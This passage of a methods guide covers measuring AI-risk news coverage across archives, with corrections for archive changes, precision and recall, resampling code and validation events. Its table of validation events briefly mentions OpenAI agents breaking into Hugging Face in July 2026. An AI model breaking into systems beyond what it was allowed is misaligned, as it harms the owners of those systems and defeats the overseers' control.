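The fourth test is to repeat an old query with the same outlets and dates and compare the results with the saved ones. Comparing lists of articles is better than comparing totals, because a total of 400 both times can hide 40 articles lost and 40 gained. Media Cloud's new system makes this easy because it derives each article's identifier from its URL, so an analyst who saved the identifiers last year can see which articles have been added or removed. Repeated searches of licensed archives vary by a few percent anyway, so only larger differences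 there need an explanation.

Finally, the analyst reads the archive's change notes and matches them to the dates that the other tests flagged. Media Cloud posts notices on its website and keeps a notes field for each outlet and collection, where contributors often record changes. Licensed archives tend to publish less about their changes. After the Tasini ruling, the Dialog service posted notices on individual newspapers' files, including a notice that all articles not written by San Jose Mercury News staff had been removed. Information Today doubted that users would easily find such notices on LexisNexis or Factiva, which usually combined newspapers into large files. The analyst reads the notes last because starting with them may lead the analyst to check only the dates they mention.

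### Repairing the series

The most reliable way to correct for changes in the archive is to count only a fixed panel of outlets that the archive held throughout the period. A workable rule is to keep an outlet if its monthly story total never falls below half of its median for the surrounding year. The panel excludes outlets that opened, closed or began to block the archive's crawler during the period. In Media Cloud, that could remove some of the newspapers that cover AI most closely, but the analyst can count those in a licensed archive and plot them separately.

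Averaging the outlets' shares with fixed weights doesn't help when an outlet drops out for a month. Suppose three outlets give AI risk 1.0%, 0.3% and 0.2% of their articles, an average of 0.5%. If the first one's feed fails, the average of the other two is 0.25%, and coverage seems to halve.

The solution is to measure each month's change using only the outlets present in both that month and the one before. If the two remaining outlets go from 0.3% to 0.33% and from 0.2% to 0.22%, their average rises by a tenth, so the series does too, from 0.5% to 0.55%. This assumes that coverage in the missing outlet changed at the same rate, which becomes harder to defend as the months pass.

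Sometimes a series has to continue in a different archive, for instance because a library cancels Factiva and buys ProQuest. The analyst can link the two series if they overlap:

```
adjusted old value = old value × (average new value ÷ average old value)
                                  both averages taken over the overlap
```

If the same newspapers average 0.40% in Factiva and 0.50% in ProQuest over six months, the analyst multiplies the Factiva values by 1.25. This ratio should be similar in each of the six months. If it ranges from 0.8 to 2, the archives differ by more than a constant factor, and it is better to plot them as separate lines. A ratio based on 20 articles is too uncertain to use.

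Analysts can rerun a whole Media Cloud series in the new index, so they don't need to link counts from before and after December 2023. Where a break remains, the data file should have a column that marks it. The University of Maryland's database has a column showing whether each record came from the original collection method or the one using GDELT, so users can separate them.

Gaps in the archive should stay blank. In a GDELT series for 2025, the weeks of 16 and 23 June have no value, and the line should break there because readers could mistake a line drawn across the gap for data. The week of 9 June should have a note saying that 18% of it is missing. The missing hours fell on a Saturday evening and a Sunday, when newspapers publish less, so dividing the count by 0.82 would overcorrect. A monthly chart should use the attention share for 1–14 June as its June figure and label it with those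 dates.

Klimin supplies a weight for each outlet and day, equal to the expected number of articles divided by the number recovered. If an outlet usually publishes 100 articles on a Wednesday and the reconstruction has 20, each recovered article counts as five. If the reconstruction has none, the weight is undefined because it would require dividing by zero, and *ReGKG-2025* warns users against filling such cells with zero.

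### When dividing by the total fails

Attention share corrects for lost articles only if the archive loses relevant articles at the same rate as all the others. The relationship is:

```
measured share = true share × (fraction of relevant articles kept
                               ÷ fraction of all articles kept)
```

In the following example, the archive loses 30% of an outlet's articles in every case, and the true share is 0.50%.

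| Articles lost | AI-risk articles kept | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | 70% | 0.50% |
| Mainly technology and opinion | 40% | 0.29% |
| Mainly sport and recipes | 95% | 0.68% |

All three cases have the same total number of articles, so they look the same on a plot of totals. The removals after the Tasini ruling resemble the second case, because essays and reviews were over-represented among the lost articles. Paywalls may have the same effect if a newspaper charges for analysis and leaves short news items free.

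In Klimin's test week, his software and GDELT's differed by an average of 1.69 points on the tone of articles that appeared in both collections. These differences mostly cancelled out, leaving his scores only 0.11 points more positive overall. But when he compared all the recovered articles with all of GDELT's, weighting the outlets equally in both, the recovered ones were 0.70 points more positive. The web archives had evidently kept a different selection of articles from the same outlets. If they tend to lose bleaker articles, a share of AI-risk coverage calculated from them would probably be too low, and neither the total nor a fixed panel would correct it.

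To check for uneven losses, the analyst can look up articles already known to exist. For a newspaper in both Factiva and Media Cloud, the analyst takes 50 relevant articles and 50 random ones on any subject from Factiva, then searches Media Cloud for their headlines. If Media Cloud has 20 of the relevant articles (40%) and 35 of the random ones (70%), as in the table's middle row, multiplying the measured share by 70 ÷ 40 gives the true share.

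With 50 articles in each group, both percentages have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the test can detect a large imbalance but isn't accurate enough for a precise correction. The analyst should repeat the test before and after any abrupt shift in the totals. If the imbalance appears only before or only after the shift, the analyst should drop the outlet from the panel for the whole period, including the years with sound data.

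## Assembling and checking a series

The corrections for false hits, missed articles, copies and changing totals can each alter the trend, sometimes in opposite directions. All four are worth working through on two months of data before plotting a longer series.

### Two months from start to finish

The figures in this example are invented. The same outlets supply the articles in both months. The query returns 1,000 hits among 400,000 articles in month A and 2,400 among 320,000 in month B. Hand-coded samples give a precision of 0.5 in month A and 0.4 in month B, and a recall of 0.8 in both. Distinct texts make up 80% of the relevant articles in month A but only 50% in month B, when more outlets ran agency reports. Among all articles, distinct texts make up 80% in both months.

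| | Month A | Month B | B ÷ A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,000 | 2,400 | 2.4 | How many articles matched the query? |
| Hits ÷ all articles | 0.25% | 0.75% | 3.0 | What share of articles matched the query? |
| Estimated relevant articles | 625 | 1,200 | 1.92 | How many articles about AI risk appeared, including copies? |
| Relevant articles ÷ all articles | 0.16% | 0.38% | 2.4 | What share of everything published was about AI risk? |
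| Distinct relevant texts | 500 | 600 | 1.2 | How many different texts about AI risk appeared? |
| Distinct relevant texts ÷ all distinct texts | 0.16% | 0.23% | 1.5 | What share of the different texts was about AI risk? |

The third row uses the formula hits × precision ÷ recall. An analyst who stopped at the second row would report that coverage had tripled, while the last row shows a rise of half. Two changes account for the difference:

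```
3.0 × (0.4 ÷ 0.5) × (0.5 ÷ 0.8) = 1.5
       precision     distinct texts
```

Recall and the share of distinct texts among all articles are the same in both months, so they cancel out.

The analyst also has to find out why the total number of articles fell from 400,000 to 320,000. If the outlets published less, the number of distinct texts about AI risk rose by a factor of 1.2 and their share rose by a factor of 1.5, as in the table. If the archive lost a random fifth of month B's articles, the true number of distinct texts that month is about 750, and both the number and the share rose by a factor of 1.5. If it lost only sport and recipes, both rose by a factor of 1.2. The analyst therefore has to test for coverage changes before doing any of this arithmetic.

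### Adding uncertainty by resampling

Precision and recall come from samples, so the estimates in the table are less exact than they look. Suppose each month the coders read 200 hits to measure precision and, to measure recall, 400 of the articles that only the broad query found.

| | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Relevant among 200 hits read | 100 | 80 |
| Found only by the broad query | 5,000 | 9,600 |
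| Relevant among 400 of these read | 10 | 10 |

Bootstrap resampling estimates how much the result depends on which articles the coders read. A program draws 200 labels at random from the 200 coded hits, returning each label before drawing the next, so some labels come up more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the other 400 labels and recalculates the number of relevant articles. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the range to plot around the estimate.

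```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def relevant(hits, accepted, others, found, n=10_000):
    precision = rng.binomial(200, accepted / 200, n) / 200
    missed = rng.binomial(400, found / 400, n) / 400
    return hits * precision + others * missed

a = relevant(1000, 100, 5000, 10)
b = relevant(2400, 80, 9600, 10)
ratio = (0.5 * b) / (0.8 * a)        # distinct texts, B ÷ A
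print(np.percentile(ratio, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

The binomial draws give the same result as drawing individual labels. The program treats the proportions of distinct texts, 0.8 and 0.5, as known. If they come from a sample, the program should resample them too, which will widen the ranges.

| B ÷ A | Estimate | 600 articles coded a month | 150 articles coded a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles | 1.92 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
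| Distinct relevant texts | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Share of distinct texts | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.5 |

Coding 600 articles a month isn't enough to show that the number of distinct texts rose. The coders would need to read about 1,100 a month to distinguish a ratio of 1.2 from no change. With 150, they couldn't be sure that even the share had risen.

Estimates based on small samples therefore rise and fall even when coverage doesn't change. If there were 625 relevant articles every month and coders read 600 articles each time, successive estimates would still differ by more than 12% about a third of the time. Readers would find explanations for many of these differences, even though they came only from sampling.

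Analysts who can't code that many articles can measure precision and recall once for a longer period, such as half a year. In each repetition, the program draws one precision and one recall and applies them to every month in that period. The monthly estimates all move up or down together, so their level is uncertain but the changes between months are much less so. This works only if the error rates were stable during the period. The analyst should calculate the range for a change directly, as the program does, because the overlap of two months' ranges is a poor guide when both depend on the same sample.

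A better classifier also reduces the uncertainty. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) estimates how many local newspaper articles discuss politics, using a keyword method (about 77% accurate) and a trained model (about 92%). When few articles were hand-labelled, the uncertainty ranges were wider for both methods, especially the keywords. The paper recommends starting with a couple of hundred carefully labelled texts, which is enough for a common subject like politics but not for measuring recall on AI risk.

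### What resampling must include

A common mistake when estimating uncertainty is to resample the machine's labels as if they were true. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used 1,000 hand-labelled tweets to correct a language model's labels for 17.7 million. Resampling only the 17.7 million would give an extremely narrow range, because sampling error is tiny in a collection that large, and would miss most of the uncertainty, which comes from the 1,000 hand-labelled tweets. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) also warns that uncorrected labels can produce ranges that are much too narrow even when the classifier is 90% accurate.

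The problem also affects any later analysis, such as a test of whether AI-risk coverage affects share prices. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, show that ordinary resampling gives invalid results when machine labels are an explanatory variable in a regression. Their alternative uses the measured error rates to simulate the true label and the machine label together, and allows for uncertainty in those rates. They study labels on individual observations, so the method would need to be adapted for a monthly series.

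If one agency report accounts for 240 of month B's 2,400 hits, about 20 of the 200 coded hits will be copies of it, and the coders will accept or reject all 20 together. The sample can still be used to estimate month B's own precision, because it reflects what the query returned. But an analyst who applies that precision to other months is treating one report as 20 separate pieces of evidence. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem, several texts by the same person, by resampling people and keeping all of each person's texts. For news, the program would resample reports and keep all of each report's copies.

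Resampling also doesn't account for errors in the coders' labels. Pournaki and Olbrich, who labelled the tweets themselves, initially disagreed on 256 of the 1,000. An AI-risk team should calculate the series separately from each coder's original labels. If the two versions lead to different conclusions, the team should revise the coding rule before collecting more data.

### Known news events

A finished series should rise when the press is known to have covered the subject heavily. The analyst should list the events and the expected responses before looking at the chart, because almost any peak has a plausible event nearby.

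| Event | Expected response |
|---|---|
| Early 2023: coverage of ChatGPT takes off | AI news rises much more than AI-risk coverage |
| 30 May 2023: statement on the risk of extinction | Sharp rise |
| May 2024: Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI | Little or no rise under a strict rule |
| July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Sharp rise in the "control incident" line, less in the main one |
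| 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon's resignation post | Sharp rise |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the signatories of the extinction statement included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the statement a good test. In a monthly series, only two days of the coverage fall in May, so the peak may appear in June. Weekly data avoid this. Both the statement and Coxon's post came on the Tuesday after an American public holiday, so newspapers probably published less than usual in those weeks, which would raise the attention share slightly.

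The number of views a post gets doesn't show how large a peak in coverage to expect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Leike's post, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An article that quoted only this complaint would not meet the coding rule.

If the expected peak is missing or small, the query may be the cause. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, as saying that AI could "kill all humans". The narrow query includes "kill everyone" but not "kill all humans". The analyst can add the phrase if they rerun the query for every year. Adding Coxon's name would guarantee a peak in September 2026, so the peak could no longer serve as a check.

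It is just as important that the series stays flat when it should. Baker and colleagues' policy uncertainty index has no large spike during the American government shutdowns of 1995–96. They found more than 8,000 articles about the shutdowns, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty. An AI-risk series that jumps whenever a company launches a product is probably counting AI news in general.

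The analyst should then read the articles behind the largest peaks, including peaks that match an expected event. Shen did this for the Wall Street Journal series and found that the peaks in its "misinformation" line came mainly from news about AI regulation, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. The label was misleading even though the peaks fell on plausible dates for AI news.

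### How well outlets and archives agree

Even a poor series will probably show the biggest events, so the quieter months are a harder test. *Measuring the Media Agenda* (Atkinson, Lovett and Baumgartner, 2014) ran 90 searches in 12 American newspapers and television networks and measured how much of the monthly variation the outlets shared.

| Subject | Pattern of coverage | Variation in common |
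|---|---|---|
| NATO | Heavy, with a large spike | 93% |
| Beach volleyball | Light, with spikes at the Olympics | 81% |
| Health maintenance organizations | Moderate, rising and falling | 74% |
| Water pollution | Light and flat | 18% |

Their model gives a rough idea of what to expect for AI risk. For a subject with 22 articles a month across the 12 outlets, it predicts 46% in common if the busiest month has about seven times the average, and 13% if it has about twice the average. Atkinson and colleagues warn that agreement on a rarely covered subject may vanish once the spikes are removed, and they advise against using such a series if it has no spikes.

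A single shared spike can produce a strong correlation between two otherwise unrelated series. In an invented example, two weekly series vary independently for a year except for one shared peak ten standard deviations high. Their correlation would be about 0.65. An analyst comparing two archives should calculate the correlation with and without the peak weeks, and check whether the two series start rising and falling in the same months.

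Published comparisons of news databases give mixed results. *Two Tales of the World* (Kwak and An, 2016) compared GDELT with Event Registry, which collects articles mainly from RSS feeds, on the first day of ten months in 2015. GDELT had 2.26 to 6.43 times as many articles. The two shared 13,867 web domains, about two thirds of Event Registry's but only 22% of GDELT's. Their daily totals had a correlation of 0.57, but with only ten days the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.88. Some of the correlation probably arises because both databases contain fewer articles at weekends.

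The two databases agreed much better on which countries appeared most often in the news, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Kwak and An infer from this that the overall trend in international coverage is consistent, but a ranking of countries is a weak test of a trend over time, since the United States will rank above Luxembourg in almost any archive. The small overlap in sources matters more for an AI-risk series, and El Ouadi and Beskow found an even smaller overlap between GDELT and Common Crawl's news archive.

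*Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (Yousuf and Habib, 2026) mostly uses Media Cloud to measure how much attention 18 newspapers and news sites in Asia and Africa gave to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and to two climate summits, then repeats the measurement with GDELT. For outlets in India, Malaysia and Nigeria, the weekly shares from the two archives correlated at 0.87. The correlation was only 0.18 for a second measure, how closely each outlet followed leading Western ones after allowing for the events themselves.

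Part of the gap may come from the search method, since the GDELT version matched only page titles while the Media Cloud version also matched article text. Two series that look alike on a chart can still produce different ratios, so an analyst who reports that coverage rose by a factor of 1.5 between two months should calculate that ratio in both archives.

Agreement between human and computer coding tends to improve over longer intervals. Baker and colleagues had people read 12,000 articles and built a second index from their judgements. It correlated with the computer's index at 0.86 by quarter from 1985 to 2012 and at 0.93 by year from 1900 to 2010. They also checked that the gap between the two indexes was unrelated to economic growth. An equivalent check for AI risk would test whether the gap between the coders' and the classifier's figures widens as AI news increases. If it does, classifier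 error probably accounts for part of the trend.

### When both archives are wrong

Two archives can agree because they have the same fault. Media Cloud and GDELT both collect articles from the open web, so a publisher that blocks crawlers may disappear from both. If the newspapers that cover AI risk most all block crawlers in the same month, the average share falls in both archives even though no newspaper has changed its coverage.

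Two archives with no outlets in common can still agree because they hold the same agency copy. Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press reported on Coxon's resignation, and her text appeared on the site of the American broadcaster PBS as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and the next morning in Fortune under her name (Huamani (2026)). If one archive held only PBS and the other only Fortune, both would record the event, but from the same reporter's article. Agency copy is common in foreign news. Yousuf and Habib found credits to the three big Western agencies on 57% of the foreign stories they coded from Bangladesh, Kenya and South Africa.

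The query can also be wrong in both places, because an outdated word list will show the same false decline everywhere.

A useful second archive therefore gets its articles differently from the first. Factiva and the Guardian's own service, for example, shouldn't lose articles because a newspaper blocks crawlers. The analyst should list the outlets that the two archives share and compare the series again without them, and then without agency reports. If the series no longer agree, the second archive was adding little evidence.

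### Other queries, outlet lists and duplicate rules

The result should also hold under reasonable changes to the method. A manageable test combines three queries, three outlet lists and three duplicate thresholds, which gives 27 estimates of the ratio of coverage in the later period to coverage in the earlier one. One of the outlet lists should leave out the outlet that publishes the most on AI risk. If the estimates range from 1.3 to 1.7, the analyst can say that coverage rose by roughly half. If they range from 0.8 to 3, the result depends on the method, and the analyst should find out which choice affects it most.

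All 27 versions use the same archive and mostly the same articles, so they are not independent confirmations. The analyst should pick the main version beforehand and publish the whole range.

Changing the definition of AI risk is a different kind of test because it changes what the series measures. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted Swedish articles by the kind of AI risk they discussed. From January 2023, articles about short-term risks increased much more than articles about long-term risks, including existential risk. Neither count is more correct, so a chart should show them separately.

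### What to publish

Other people can check a series only if they can repeat the steps.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Query | The exact string, with brackets, language settings and date limits |
| Date run | The day of every search or download |
| Outlets | Names and archive identifiers, with any additions or removals |
| Totals | Hits and all articles for each outlet and period, before correction |
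| Labelled sample | Web addresses, each coder's labels and how the analyst drew the sample |
| Model | Exact version, prompt and every label it produced |
| Duplicates | The matching rule, threshold and time window |
| Known gaps | Dates and outlets affected, and how the series treats them |

The date of a search can affect its results even for articles that are years old. When Factiva's count of Associated Press articles jumped in 2019, Karstens and colleagues found that the increase affected only articles published from 2015 onwards. The same search could therefore have shown a rise beginning in 2015 if run that October, but not if run in June.

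Publishing the totals lets readers try other denominators and outlet weights without repeating the searches. Copyright usually rules out publishing the articles, but a list of URLs and labels is enough to let others reread a sample. Yousuf and Habib released their code, codebook and prompts but not the articles, which belong to the outlets.

Known gaps should appear in the data file as well as in the notes, because people often reuse a file without reading the notes. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) excludes data from the affected outlets, but not from others, for the months when newspaper chains blocked GDELT's crawlers. An AI-risk series can treat its own gaps the same way, including the weeks missing from GDELT in 2025.
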